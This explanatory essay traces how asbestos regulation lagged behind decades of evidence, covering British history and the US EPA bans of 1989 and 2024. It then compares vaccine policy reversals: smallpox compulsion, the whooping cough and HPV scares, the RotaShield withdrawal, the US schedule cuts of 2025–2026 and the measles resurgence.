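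If each year of asbestos use causes 100 deaths 40 years later, a government that waits for the first death has already committed the country to 4,000. If it bans asbestos in 1990, people keep dying at the same rate until 2030, and until then the ban appears to achieve nothing.

Asbestos use grew for most of the twentieth century, which made the problem worse. If use grows by 5 per cent a year, it increases sevenfold in 40 years, so this year's use will eventually cause seven deaths for each one doctors record now. Latency also varies from person to person, so the first deaths are few and spread out, and doctors can easily attribute them to tuberculosis or smoking.

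Falling dust levels also make it hard to prove that current conditions are dangerous, a problem Gee and Greenberg call the "latency lacuna". By the time researchers can show what the dust of 1930 did to workers, the factory has installed better fans, and its managers can say the results describe conditions that no longer exist. They may be right, but testing the claim takes another 20 to 40 years, and conditions will have changed again by then.

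The workers people see are the healthy ones. When Gee visited British asbestos plants in the 1980s as a trade union adviser, workers told him about the pensioners who still came to the annual party after decades in the factory, but the evidence of harm was those who had died or were too ill to come.

### The warnings from 1898 to 1964

Lucy Deane, the inspector who gave the 1898 warning, wrote that only reliable comparisons of death rates would be convincing, and that she had neither the time nor the opportunity to collect them. In 1899 the London doctor Montague Murray saw a 33-year-old asbestos worker who said he was the last survivor of ten people in his workroom. Murray described the case to a government inquiry in 1906, but added that the disease was now less likely because factories took considerable trouble over dust. Nobody checked the worker's claim or Murray's, and the inquiry left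 asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease.

In the same year, a French inspector reported about 50 deaths among women who worked in asbestos textiles. By 1918, insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers. Insurers could decline a risk that looked bad without proof of harm.

In 1930, Edward Merewether, a medical inspector, and Charles Price, a factory inspector, published the first proper health survey of asbestos workers. They examined 363 workers in Britain and found asbestosis in a quarter of them. The rate was 66 per cent among those with at least twenty years in the job and zero among those with less than four. These figures were probably too low, because the survey left out workers who had already quit through illness.

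Dust regulations followed in 1931, along with medical checks and compensation. These were the first such rules in the world, but they were barely enforced and did not cover the people who installed insulation or cut asbestos boards, many of whom breathed more dust than factory workers did.

Doctors began reporting lung cancer in asbestos workers in the 1930s, and Germany recognised it as an industrial disease in 1943. In 1953 Turner Brothers, the British manufacturer, asked the epidemiologist Richard Doll to study its workforce in Rochdale. Doll found that people who had worked with asbestos for twenty years or more had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. The company's directors tried to suppress the result, but he published it in 1955. The British government took another thirty years to compensate workers for asbestos lung cancer, and even then it compensated only those who also had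 asbestosis.

Smoking made the cause of these cancers harder to establish. A later American study found that asbestos alone multiplied the risk of lung cancer by five, smoking alone by ten, and the two together by more than fifty. An employer could therefore blame cigarettes for a cancer that the worker would probably not have developed without asbestos.

The findings on mesothelioma were harder to explain away, since the disease is very rare in people never exposed to asbestos. In 1960 the pathologist Christopher Wagner and his colleagues described 47 cases from the asbestos-mining districts of South Africa. They found earlier exposure in 45 of them, including people who had played on waste dumps as children.

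In London, Muriel Newhouse examined the records of 76 mesothelioma patients. More than half had worked with asbestos or lived with someone who did, and a third of the others had lived within half a mile of one factory. In the United States, Irving Selikoff could not get company records, so he used a trade union's. Of 392 insulation workers with at least twenty years' exposure, 339 had asbestosis. Selikoff and Newhouse presented their results in New York in October 1964, by which time most experts accepted that asbestos caused mesothelioma.

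Historians disagree about how much blame the industry and its regulators deserve. Geoffrey Tweedale used Turner's archive in *Magic Mineral to Killer Dust* (2000) to argue that the company knew of the danger and evaded its responsibilities. In *The Way from Dusty Death* (2001), Peter Bartrip replied that managers and inspectors had mostly acted reasonably by the standards of their time.

Bartrip's defence is strongest for the early years. Deane's report justified better ventilation and a study of death rates, but hardly a ban on a material that prevented fires. After 1930 there was no good reason to leave builders and insulation workers unprotected. By 1965 the evidence supported a ban on most uses, but Britain did not complete its ban until 1999.

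### How asbestos stayed on sale

Companies hid some of what they knew. The industry had two unpublished American reports of excess respiratory cancers in mice. In 1935 the president of Raybestos-Manhattan, an American manufacturer, wrote that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are". Lawyers for injured workers uncovered much of this evidence decades later.

Secrecy can't explain the whole delay. The research of the early 1960s appeared in open journals and received newspaper and television coverage, yet asbestos imports into today's EU countries did not peak until the mid-1970s.

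After 1964 the industry relied more on the argument that people could use asbestos safely if they kept dust below a set level. British rules of 1969 limited factory air to 2 million fibres per cubic metre. Officials chose this figure without considering cancer. The epidemiologist Julian Peto later told a government inquiry that one worker in ten would develop asbestosis at that level. By 1984 the limit was 0.5 million for white asbestos and 0.2 million for brown.

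The lower exposure limits surely prevented some disease, but workers had reason to doubt each new assurance of safety. By 1986 the International Agency for Research on Cancer had concluded that all three types caused cancer and that no safe level of exposure was known.

Defenders of white asbestos called their policy "controlled use". They had a serious scientific point, since many researchers consider white asbestos less dangerous than blue or brown. Britain acted on that distinction, banning blue and brown asbestos in 1985 but leaving white asbestos on sale until 1999.

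Controlled use could work tolerably in a factory with good extraction fans. It was much less realistic on building sites, where an electrician might drill through a board without knowing it contained asbestos. Researchers had mostly studied factories, a focus Peto later called a "stupid mistake".

Canada, a major asbestos exporter, challenged the French ban at the WTO, arguing that controlled use was an alternative. It lost in 2000 and again on appeal in 2001. The appeal body found that nobody had shown controlled use to be effective, so France did not have to accept it in place of a ban. It also held that a government may base health policy on respected scientific opinion even if most scientists disagree.

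Jobs and prices also delayed the bans. Employers and workers both had reason to defend the plants that provided their profits and wages. Asbestos was cheap because manufacturers paid for little of the damage it caused, most of which fell on sick workers, their families, the health service and the owners of buildings. Cartels also worked to keep substitutes off the market.

Gee and Greenberg conclude from this history that governments should follow up reports from inspectors and family doctors, monitor workers' health for decades, and make producers pay the full cost of harm so that safer materials can compete. They also argue that scientists guard too much against false alarms and too little against missed hazards. Asbestos favours that last argument because the alarm proved true and substitutes were available. The case for monitoring is stronger, because records of exposure and death would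 also have shown that asbestos was safe if it had been.

### What the delay cost

Mesothelioma killed 75,151 people in Britain between 1981 and 2024, according to figures in HSE's *Mesothelioma mortality statistics by geographical area for Great Britain, 2026* (2026). More than 47,000 of them died after 2004, five years after Britain banned asbestos.

Peto and his colleagues forecast in *The Lancet* in 1995 that annual deaths among men would peak around 2020, at between 2,700 and 3,300. Actual deaths among men averaged 2,091 a year from 2011 to 2020 and fell to 1,802 in 2023, according to *HSE Publishes Asbestos-related Disease Statistics for 2025*, a summary by the law firm Boys & Maughan. The forecast overstated the peak by at least a quarter.

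One possible reason why mesothelioma deaths declined earlier among men, according to HSE's *Mesothelioma statistics for Great Britain, 2025* (2025), is that heavy exposure in shipbuilding and similar industries ended before exposure in construction. The report predicts that women's deaths will stay at 400 to 500 a year through the 2020s. If that explanation is right, the controls and withdrawals that came before the bans saved many lives.

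British mesothelioma deaths also allow a rough estimate of the harm from each year of delay. They averaged 2,508 a year from 2011 to 2020, according to Weightmans' *Mesothelioma deaths continue to fall*. Assuming a latency of 40 years, these deaths reflect exposure from 1971 to 1980. Each year of exposure in that decade therefore led to about 2,500 deaths, or about 5,000 if asbestos caused a similar number of deaths from lung cancer, as HSE estimates. A ban in 1970 would have saved only some of these people, because builders would still have disturbed the asbestos already in place.

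The Dutch study for Greenpeace avoids part of this problem because it directly estimated the savings from an earlier ban. Averaged over the 28 years from 1965 to 1993, an earlier ban would have saved about 1,200 people and 1.5 billion guilders per year of delay, though the true figure would have varied from year to year with the amount of asbestos in use.

### The American ban that failed

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restrict chemicals already on the market if they posed an "unreasonable risk". The EPA chose asbestos as its test case. It announced its plans in 1979 and issued a rule in 1989 that would have banned almost all asbestos products in three stages by 1997.

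Rothschild's *Unreasonable Risk* (2023) uses the EPA's archives to show that politics took up much of the ten years that critics of the law often attribute to cost-benefit analysis. From 1981 to 1983, President Reagan's appointees sought a voluntary agreement with the industry. EPA staff had proposals ready by spring 1984, but the White House budget office wanted the workplace safety agency to deal with asbestos instead. EPA officials also objected to putting a monetary value on lives, which left their case weaker than it needed to be.

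Manufacturers sued, and in October 1991 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out most of the rule. The law required the EPA to choose the "least burdensome" measure that would give adequate protection. Judge Smith explained for a unanimous court in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) that the EPA had compared a ban only with no further action, and had not calculated what stricter workplace controls might achieve.

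The EPA expected the rule to save 202 lives, or 148 after discounting, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million. That is roughly $2 million to $5 million per life, within the range that economists used to value deaths from Germany's reactor closures. But some parts of the rule would have cost far more per life. Banning asbestos pipe would have saved about three lives for $128 million to $227 million.

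The judges also objected that the EPA had not properly assessed the substitutes. Making plastic pipe requires vinyl chloride, which causes cancer, and there was credible evidence that asbestos-free replacement brakes might cause crashes in older cars. This criticism was fair because a ban can replace one harm with another, just as closing nuclear reactors can lead to more deaths from coal.

Latency also caused problems in the EPA's calculation, which counted benefits only up to 2000 and listed all later ones as "unquantified". The court pointed out that a worker who was twenty at the time would still face the hazard more than thirty years after the count stopped. Counting benefits over a longer period would have strengthened the case for the ban.

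The judges wanted the EPA to discount each death from the date of illness rather than the date of exposure, which would have weakened the case for a ban. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, a death 40 years away counts as less than a third of a death today, so the longer a substance takes to kill, the smaller the calculated benefit of banning it.

Rothschild argues that the EPA could have justified the ban with information it already had. That seems plausible for brakes, which accounted for nearly three-quarters of the expected benefits, but less so for pipe. Smith wrote that the court would have been tempted to uphold the ban on brakes if the figures had been the only issue in dispute.

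The court later confirmed that the EPA could still ban products no longer being made (Environmental Law Reporter, 1992). The agency did not try to ban another existing chemical under the same power until Congress changed the law in 2016. American asbestos use fell anyway, from about 800,000 tonnes in 1973 to less than 50,000 by the time of the ruling, as lawsuits and public fear drove buyers away.

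### The 2024 rule and its survival

The 2016 amendments removed the "least burdensome" requirement and barred the EPA from considering costs when deciding whether a risk is unreasonable, though the agency must still weigh costs when choosing a remedy. In return, Democrats accepted tighter limits on states' power to regulate chemicals. Rothschild thinks they made a bad bargain, because political obstruction and missing estimates had done more damage in the 1980s than the duty to weigh costs.

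In March 2024 the EPA banned the remaining known uses of white asbestos, the only type that American companies still imported. The rule (EPA, 2024) covers gaskets, certain brakes and the diaphragms that some plants use to make chlorine. Only eight chlorine plants still used asbestos, and they made less than a third of the country's output, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). Imports for those plants had to stop at once. A company with several plants has five years to convert the first, eight for the second and twelve for the third, so the last use should end by 2037, according to the law firm Goldberg Segalla.

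The Trump administration told the court in June 2025 that it would reconsider parts of the rule. Within weeks it changed its mind and said it would consider issuing guidance instead, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration backs off asbestos rule repeal*. By June 2026 its lawyers were defending the ban, as Borst (2026) reported in *EPA defends Biden-era asbestos ban in court*. Chemical companies argued that the ban went too far, and a steelworkers' union, firefighters and public health groups that it did not go far enough.

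On 19 November 2026 the Fifth Circuit dismissed all the challenges. In *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA*, Judge Engelhardt (2026) wrote that none of the challengers had shown standing, which requires proof that the rule injured them or their members in a way a court could remedy. The industry groups had barely addressed the question. Gelman (2026) points out in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* that the union had described thousands of workers at risk but had not named one.

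The ban has therefore survived in the Fifth Circuit, which struck down its predecessor, but the judges did not decide whether it was lawful. Two months earlier, the same court struck down a similar EPA rule on the solvent methylene chloride (Bergeson 2026, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review and Vacates Methylene Chloride*). A better-prepared challenge to another chemical rule could succeed. The asbestos ban is probably safer than this suggests, because most of the industry has already switched to other methods and has little reason to go back.

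### Substitutes and the pace of the bans

These bans mostly completed a withdrawal that stricter rules, lawsuits and bad publicity had begun, and none of them was abrupt. The British industry had stopped using blue asbestos before an official inquiry recommended a ban in 1979. Asbestos imports into today's EU countries fell from more than 800,000 tonnes in 1980 to 100,000 in 1993, six years before the EU adopted its ban. Member states then had until 2005 to apply it, and existing chlorine plants could keep their asbestos diaphragms for longer.

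A lack of substitutes does not justify the delay in banning most asbestos products. American oil refineries were using mineral wool insulation in the 1940s, and by the 1970s manufacturers could replace asbestos in most of its uses. *The Lancet* nevertheless opposed a complete ban in 1967, calling asbestos "often irreplaceable". It offered little evidence for this claim, which doctors had no special expertise to judge. Substitutes were harder to find for replacement brakes and chlorine diaphragms, so a ban in 1965 would have needed to exempt them.

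Because the process was slow, the final bans cost little and caused little controversy, but by then most of the harm could not be undone. Other countries are still adding to that harm. Russia, Kazakhstan, China and Brazil mine asbestos, and the world uses more than a million tonnes a year, mostly in Asia.

### Buildings, lawsuits and bankruptcies

A ban on selling asbestos does not remove the asbestos already in walls and ceilings. About 300,000 non-domestic buildings in Britain contain it. In 2022 a parliamentary committee called for its removal from all of them within 40 years, but the government refused to set a deadline. Officials argue that undamaged asbestos is safer left alone, because removing it releases fibres. Supporters of a deadline reply that boards and pipe lagging deteriorate, and that maintenance workers will keep disturbing them by accident. Gelman notes that the American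 rule also leaves old asbestos in buildings.

The lawsuits will also continue for decades. In 1973 the same Fifth Circuit ruled for an insulation worker, which opened the way for mass claims in the United States. Researchers at the RAND Corporation estimated that companies and insurers had spent $70 billion on asbestos litigation by the end of 2002, and that claimants received about 42 cents of each dollar. American claims brought the insurance market Lloyd's of London close to collapse in the early 1990s. In 1994 Turner Brothers arranged to pay up to £1 billion, and the American company that later bought the business went bankrupt in 2001.

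Johns Manville, the world's largest asbestos company, filed for bankruptcy in 1982, while still profitable, to deal with the claims against it. One of its former directors later wrote that research, clear warnings and strict dust control could have saved lives, and probably "the stockholders, the industry and, for that matter, the product". Since the mid-1990s, the trust that took over Manville's liabilities has paid victims a tenth or less of what it considers their claims worth.

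## How vaccination policy gave way to opposition, and what followed

Asbestos took decades to harm the people who breathed it, so governments that waited for proof acted too late. Governments that cut back vaccination have usually faced the reverse problem. A suspected side effect appears within days of vaccination, and newspapers report the child's story. The disease returns months or years after the cutback, and nobody can predict which children will catch it.

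Opposition to vaccines has led to three kinds of policy change that people often confuse. A government that ends compulsion stops punishing parents who refuse, but still offers and recommends the vaccine. One that suspends a recommendation stops urging people to get the vaccine, but keeps it available. When a product is withdrawn, even people who want it can't get it.

### Smallpox: from repeated fines to a conscience clause

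In 1796 the English doctor Edward Jenner showed that infecting people with cowpox, a mild disease, protected them from smallpox. Doctors had previously used variolation, deliberately infecting people with smallpox. In Boston's epidemic of 1721, about 2 per cent of variolated patients died, compared with 14.9 per cent of those who caught the disease naturally, according to *Vaccine Hesitancy*. But unlike people vaccinated with cowpox, variolated patients could spread smallpox to others.

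Parliament made vaccination compulsory for infants in England and Wales in 1853, with a fine of up to £1, but provided few means of enforcing it. An 1867 act let the local boards that ran poor relief pay for prosecutions out of public funds, and let courts fine parents repeatedly over the same child. Petitions for repeal soon reached Parliament, as *Rise and Growth of Vaccination Law* records, and in February 1871 the House of Commons appointed a committee to review the law, which backed compulsion. A smallpox epidemic was then killing about 40,000 people in England and Wales, and later that year Parliament required every board to employ a vaccination officer.

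Parents had good reason to complain. Vaccinators cut a baby's arm in several places and often used fluid from another child's blister, which occasionally passed on syphilis. Rich families could easily pay repeated fines, but poor parents could lose their furniture or go to prison.

Leicester became the centre of resistance. Thousands of parents there were awaiting prosecution on 23 March 1885, when protesters marched through the town. The organisers put the crowd at as many as 100,000. Voters then elected a board that stopped prosecuting, and within a few years only a small share of the town's babies were vaccinated.

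Leicester officials still tried to contain smallpox by isolating patients in hospital, quarantining their households and disinfecting their homes. They also relied on vaccination more than the town's campaigners liked to admit. In the 1894 article *Small-Pox and Vaccination at Leicester*, Glover reported that the medical officer, inspectors and nurses had all been revaccinated, as had other people in each patient's house. An outbreak in Leicester in 1892 and 1893 caused about 360 cases and 21 deaths. Gloucester, which had also neglected vaccination but was much worse at isolating patients, had nearly 2,000 cases and 434 deaths in 1895 and 1896.

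A royal commission studied vaccination from 1889 to 1896 and concluded that it worked, but recommended ending repeated penalties and exempting parents with honest objections. The Vaccination Act of 1898 followed this advice. Parents escaped punishment if, within four months of the birth, they satisfied magistrates that they conscientiously believed vaccination would harm the child. The act also replaced vaccine fluid taken from other children with a safer product from calves, and sent vaccinators to people's homes. It would expire after five years unless Parliament renewed it.

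Many doctors were appalled. *The Vaccination Bill*, an editorial in the medical weekly The Hospital, called the measure "a Bill for the promotion of small-pox" and mocked ministers for thinking that ending compulsion would encourage vaccination. But for several years the ministers seemed to be right, as the share of infants vaccinated rose from about 60 per cent in 1898 to about 75 per cent in 1905. The conscience clause can't explain the whole rise, because the safer vaccine, the home visits and a frightening epidemic in 1901 and 1902 must also have helped.

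Getting an exemption was still a nuisance, because parents had to persuade a magistrate in public. But *Annotations* (1901), a column in the same journal, complained that some magistrates excused any father who said he would take the risk, although the act required a sincere belief that the vaccine was harmful. In 1907 Parliament made exemption much easier by letting parents sign a declaration before a commissioner for oaths instead, for a fee of 1s to 1s 6d, as *The Surreptitious Abolition of Compulsory Vaccination* (1907) explained. By the First World War, only about half of infants were vaccinated. *The British Attitude Towards Vaccination Laws* (1913), another article in the journal, argued that "compulsion always begets resistance", but also that more and more people will use an easy way round a law, and British experience supports both claims.

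The compromise kept order better than repeated prosecution had. People also remained reasonably well protected from smallpox, though perhaps not because of infant vaccination. About 2,500 people died of the disease in England and Wales in 1902, but after 1905 it usually killed very few people each year, even as vaccination declined. Isolation hospitals, checks at ports and emergency vaccination contained most outbreaks. A mild strain caused more than 10,000 cases a year in the late 1920s but killed few people. Parliament ended compulsion altogether in 1948.

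Glasgow's smallpox outbreak of 1900–1902 suggests that people wait too long to get vaccinated in an emergency when the choice is voluntary. The city had more than 400 cases in 1900, but only 8,001 people over the age of ten got revaccinated that year, out of a total population of more than 750,000. Over 400,000 did the following year, as smallpox spread. According to *Progress in State Medicine* (1903), none of those 400,000 caught the disease, while there were 2,255 cases between April 1900 and May 1902 among people who had refused. The public health doctor John McVail concluded that Britain should require revaccination, as Germany had since 1874. Scotland had no conscience clause at the time, so the outbreak is not evidence against the English one.

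### Whooping cough in Japan and Britain

Whooping cough, or pertussis, is most dangerous to babies. After doctors adopted a vaccine made from whole killed bacteria, annual cases in the United States fell from 157 per 100,000 people in the early 1940s to fewer than one by 1973, according to *Pertussis resurgence*. In 1980s trials that compared five such vaccines with newer ones, four prevented between 83 and 98 per cent of illness and the fifth did far worse, according to *Pertussis (Whooping Cough)*. But the whole-cell vaccines had unpleasant side effects. *Vaccine chronicle in Japan* reports that 10 per cent of vaccinated Japanese children developed a fever and more than half had redness at the injection site.

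Two Japanese children died after whooping cough vaccination in the winter of 1974 to 1975, and the government stopped using the vaccine in February. It resumed vaccination within months, but only for children aged two and over, which left out the babies most likely to die of the disease. Many doctors switched to a combined vaccine without the whooping cough component. Whooping cough vaccination coverage fell from about 80 per cent in 1974 to about 10 per cent in 1976. Japan recorded 393 cases and no deaths in 1974, and about 13,000 cases and 41 deaths in 1979.

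The scare did speed up the development of a substitute. Japanese scientists developed an "acellular" vaccine, which contains only a few purified parts of the bacterium and causes less fever. Japan introduced it in 1981, and cases fell again. Most rich countries later switched to vaccines of this type, although their protection fades faster.

The British government never suspended its recommendation of the whooping cough vaccine, but coverage still fell sharply. In 1974 doctors at a London children's hospital described 36 children who had seizures or other neurological illness after the vaccine. Television and newspapers publicised the cases, and some doctors advised parents against vaccination. Coverage fell from about 80 per cent to about 30 per cent by 1978, and an epidemic of more than 100,000 recorded cases killed 36 people.

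A national study funded by the British government estimated in 1981 that the vaccine caused lasting brain damage in about one in 310,000 injections. Even that figure was probably too high. In 1988 a High Court judge reviewed the evidence at length and found no proof that the vaccine caused permanent damage. In 2006, researchers led by Samuel Berkovic tested 14 patients whose brain disease had been blamed on the vaccine, and found that 11 had a mutation in a gene linked to severe childhood epilepsy. Fever after an injection might have set off a first seizure, but those children would almost certainly have become ill anyway.

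In a 1998 *Lancet* paper, Eugene Gangarosa and colleagues found that whooping cough was 10 to 100 times as common in countries where opposition had disrupted vaccination as in countries where coverage had stayed high. Countries count cases differently, so the exact ratio is unreliable, but those differences are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

### Japan's nine years without an HPV recommendation

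The human papillomavirus (HPV) causes nearly all cervical cancer, usually decades after infection. Japan began funding vaccination against it in 2010 and reached 70 to 80 per cent of girls aged 12 to 16. In March 2013 the newspaper *Asahi Shimbun* reported on a teenager who had trouble walking and doing arithmetic after her injections. Other papers then ran stories about girls in chronic pain, as *Resilience to HPV vaccine safety scares in seven countries* recounts. Japan added the vaccine to its national programme in April, and the health ministry stopped actively recommending it in June.

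Girls could still get the vaccine for free. The only change was that local authorities stopped sending reminders, but coverage fell below 1 per cent within a year. Governments seldom stop recommending a vaccine they consider safe, so parents reasonably took the change as a warning.

Investigators found no causal link between the vaccine and the reported symptoms. The best-known Japanese study used a Nagoya city survey in which nearly 30,000 young women answered questions about 24 symptoms, including headaches, memory problems and difficulty walking. Sadao Suzuki and Akihiro Hosono reported in 2018 that vaccinated women were not significantly more likely to have them. Fewer than half of the women contacted replied, so the survey could have missed a rare effect, but it provided no evidence of a large one. Japan has no national vaccination register, which would have let researchers compare medical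 records quickly instead of sending questionnaires.

The government resumed its recommendation only in April 2022. By 2024 an estimated 39 per cent of eligible girls had received at least one dose.

In *The Lancet Public Health* in 2020, Kate Simms and colleagues estimated how many cancers and deaths would result from Japan's loss of HPV vaccine coverage. Using a model of HPV transmission, progression to cancer, screening and treatment, they compared what happened from 2013 to 2019 with a scenario in which coverage had stayed at about 70 per cent. They estimated that the loss would lead to 24,600 to 27,300 additional cancers and 5,000 to 5,700 additional deaths over the lifetimes of women born between 1994 and 2007. Restoring coverage in 2020, two years before Japan acted, and offering the vaccine to those who had missed it could have prevented 3,000 to 3,400 of those deaths. If coverage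 was not restored in 2020, they expected another 700 to 800 deaths among girls who turned 12 that year.

These are forecasts, and better screening or treatment could make them too high. But *Potential for cervical cancer incidence and death resulting from Japan’s current policy* reached slightly higher numbers with a much simpler method, based on how many women would be exposed to the virus without protection. Early data are also consistent with the forecasts. *Can Catch-Up Vaccinations Fill the Void* reports more infections with the two most dangerous HPV types among women who missed the vaccine, and more abnormal screening results at ages 20 and 21. According to the paper, the lost protection is unlikely to be fully recovered, because the vaccine works best before a person becomes sexually active.

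Ireland had a similar scare two years later but kept its recommendation. Health officials worked with doctors and patients to answer parents' fears, and Laura Brennan, a young woman dying of cervical cancer, became the public face of the campaign.

| Scare | Government's response | Coverage before | Lowest coverage | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whooping cough, Japan, 1975 | Stopped vaccination, then raised the age to two | About 80% | About 10% | After a new vaccine in 1981 |
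| Whooping cough, Britain, 1974 | Kept recommending | About 80% | About 30% | Above 90% by the early 1990s |
| HPV, Japan, 2013 | Stopped recommending | 70–80% | Below 1% | 39% by 2024 |
| HPV, Ireland, 2015 | Kept recommending | 87% | 51% | About 70% within two years |

In both pairs, coverage fell further where the government had ordered a suspension. Japan may also have started with less trust, so these four episodes can't show how much of the difference the suspensions caused. They do show that a vaccination programme can lose most of its coverage to fear even when the government changes no rules.

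### RotaShield: how surveillance led to a fast withdrawal

Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in young children. Before vaccines, it killed between 352,000 and 592,000 people a year, mostly in poor countries, and sent about two million to hospital, according to *The dichotomy of pathogens and allergens in vaccination approaches*. American regulators approved the first vaccine, RotaShield, on 31 August 1998.

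The trials had left one worry, because five of 10,054 vaccinated infants developed intussusception, compared with one of 4,633 given a placebo. In this condition, one part of the bowel slides into the next and blocks it. Doctors can usually treat it, but it can be fatal without treatment. The difference between the groups could easily have been due to chance. A trial of 10,000 infants is too small to detect a risk of one in 10,000, because that risk would add only one case on average.

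Officials approved the vaccine but prepared to watch for intussusception. *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception* describes how they listed it on the package insert, recommended monitoring, and created a search term for it in the national database where doctors and parents report suspected side effects. By 7 July 1999, the database held 15 reports of intussusception. On 16 July, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, recommended suspending the vaccine.

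Fifteen reports did not prove anything by themselves. About 51 in every 100,000 American infants developed intussusception each year anyway, and doctors had given about 1.5 million doses. The number of cases to expect by coincidence in the week after a dose was therefore

1,500,000 × (51 ÷ 100,000) ÷ 52 ≈ 15.

But doctors report only a fraction of cases, and most of the 15 occurred within a week after the first dose. That was enough to justify a pause while researchers learned more.

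Trudy Murphy and colleagues then compared 429 infants who had developed intussusception with 1,763 similar infants who had not. The infants with intussusception were about 22 times as likely to have had their first dose 3 to 14 days earlier. The manufacturer withdrew RotaShield on 15 October, when there were 101 confirmed cases. Later estimates put the risk at about one in 10,000 vaccinated infants, with a range of one in 5,000 to one in 12,000 (*Intussusception in children under five years of age in Enugu, Nigeria*).

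This only partly fits the usual definition of a late reversal, because the vaccine had been in use for less than a year. The reversal was abrupt, and the suspension was good governance. Officials had named the hazard in advance, knew how often it occurred without the vaccine, and began a proper study while the programme was on hold. Japan's health ministry had none of this in place when it suspended its HPV recommendation, and it set no criterion for ending the suspension.

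Replacing the vaccine took much longer. Regulators wanted proof that any successor was safer, so two companies each tested a new vaccine on more than 60,000 infants. Both vaccines reached the market in 2006. Later monitoring showed that they also cause intussusception, but only in about one or two infants per 100,000, according to *Childhood Intussusception*. Regulators kept them on the market because the benefit was much larger than this risk.

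Britain showed in 1992 that a vaccine can be withdrawn without interrupting vaccination. Laboratory surveillance found that measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccines containing one strain of mumps virus caused mild meningitis in about one in 11,000 children. The health department switched to a brand with a different strain that September, and coverage stayed above 90 per cent. Japan had the same problem with its own MMR vaccine, stopped using it in 1993, and went back to separate vaccines.

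### What the RotaShield gap cost poor countries

American regulators weighed the risk for American children. Rotavirus killed perhaps 20 to 60 of them a year but put more than 50,000 in hospital. Vaccinating all four million babies born each year would have caused about 400 cases of intussusception, nearly all treatable. Even in the United States, the vaccine probably prevented more serious illness than it caused, though parents could reasonably prefer to wait for a safer one.

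In poor countries the case for using RotaShield was much stronger. Rotavirus killed roughly one child in 300 worldwide. If the vaccine prevented half of those deaths, it would have saved one life for every 600 children vaccinated and caused one case of intussusception for every 10,000. That is about 17 lives saved per case, so the benefit would have far outweighed the harm even if every case had been fatal. The assumption of half is plausible, because a trial in Ghana, published in 2013, found that RotaShield prevented about 60 per cent of rotavirus illness.

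The ethicist Charles Weijer argued in the *BMJ* in 2000 that trials should continue in developing countries for this reason. But health ministers there would have had to give children a vaccine that Americans had rejected as unsafe, and few wanted to. RotaShield never came into routine use outside the United States.

*The Rotavirus Vaccine Landscape, an Update* says that "several million deaths" occurred before the replacements arrived. That is roughly how many people died of rotavirus in those seven years, but the withdrawal did not cause all of those deaths. New vaccines reach poor countries slowly. The World Health Organization (WHO) did not recommend rotavirus vaccines for every country until 2009, three years after the replacements went on sale. If RotaShield had reached only one child in ten during those seven years and prevented half of the deaths among them, it would have saved between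 120,000 and 210,000 lives. This is a rough illustration, not an estimate, but it suggests that the withdrawal led to many deaths even on pessimistic assumptions about the vaccine's reach and effectiveness.

The withdrawal was therefore a mixed success. Pausing the vaccine in the United States was sound, and the larger trials led to safer replacements. But the US decision also determined what was available in the rest of the world, and nobody was responsible for estimating how many children elsewhere would go without the vaccine.

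### American vaccine policy since 2025

The most abrupt recent changes have come from the US federal government. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, a panel of outside experts, advises the CDC on which vaccines to recommend. States decide which vaccines schoolchildren must have, but the recommendations influence doctors, insurers and many state laws. In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, removed all 17 members and appointed his own. He accused the old panel of conflicts of interest and said replacing all its members was necessary to restore public confidence.

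The new members voted to weaken recommendations on the hepatitis B vaccine for newborns and on Covid-19 vaccines. The CDC went further on 5 January 2026, when it began recommending that all children be vaccinated against 11 diseases instead of 17. It kept measles on the list but dropped rotavirus, among others, leaving the decision on rotavirus vaccination to parents and doctors.

The administration pointed to Denmark, which routinely vaccinates against fewer diseases. A vaccine that is worthwhile in one country may not be in another. Geigner (2026) relays a Danish official's reply that Denmark has free universal health care, fewer serious outcomes from the diseases it leaves off its schedule, and a population that largely trusts the government. The CDC also made the change without its usual scientific review, whereas the RotaShield suspension had followed a specific safety signal.

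Medical groups led by the American Academy of Pediatrics sued, and on 16 March 2026 Judge Brian Murphy blocked the January cuts, set aside the panel's votes and barred 13 of Kennedy's appointees from serving. Murphy found that Kennedy had broken a law requiring balanced advisory panels and had chosen "distinctly unqualified" people, according to *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026). The government appealed only the ruling on the appointees. At a hearing on 6 October, some appeals judges doubted whether Murphy had explained the legal basis for blocking them.

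The ruling protected the old schedule but left nobody to update it. By the hearing, the panel had not met since March and had cancelled two meetings, so it could not issue recommendations on flu shots or anything else. Firing every adviser at once had left the system unable to correct mistakes, including any in the old schedule.

President Trump meanwhile tried another route, signing an executive order that recommended fewer vaccines for most children and asked parents and doctors to space them out (Law360's *Trump Revives Push To Reduce Kids' Vaccine Schedule*). In September 2025, California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed an alliance to issue their own recommendations, while Florida's surgeon general announced a plan to end all the state's vaccine mandates. A coalition of states is also suing over the federal cuts. A federal judge in California let the case proceed because the states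 had plausibly argued that the cuts could raise their health costs and force them to rewrite laws (Law360's *State Coalition Can Pursue Challenge To HHS Vax Overhaul*).

### The return of measles

By 3 December 2026 the United States had recorded 6,943 measles cases that year, up from 2,289 in 2025 and the most since 1991, according to the CDC's *Ongoing Measles Transmission in the United States* (2026). About 97 per cent of patients were unvaccinated or had an unknown vaccination status, and 775 needed hospital care, according to Xinhua's *U.S. reports nearly 7,000 measles cases in 2026* (2026). The CDC counted 12 deaths. State health departments counted at least 15, nine of them in Pennsylvania, according to Parkinson's *Measles Update* (2026).

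On 17 November the Pan American Health Organization, the WHO's regional office, withdrew the measles elimination status that the country had held since 2000. A country loses the status when the same strain spreads continuously for at least a year.

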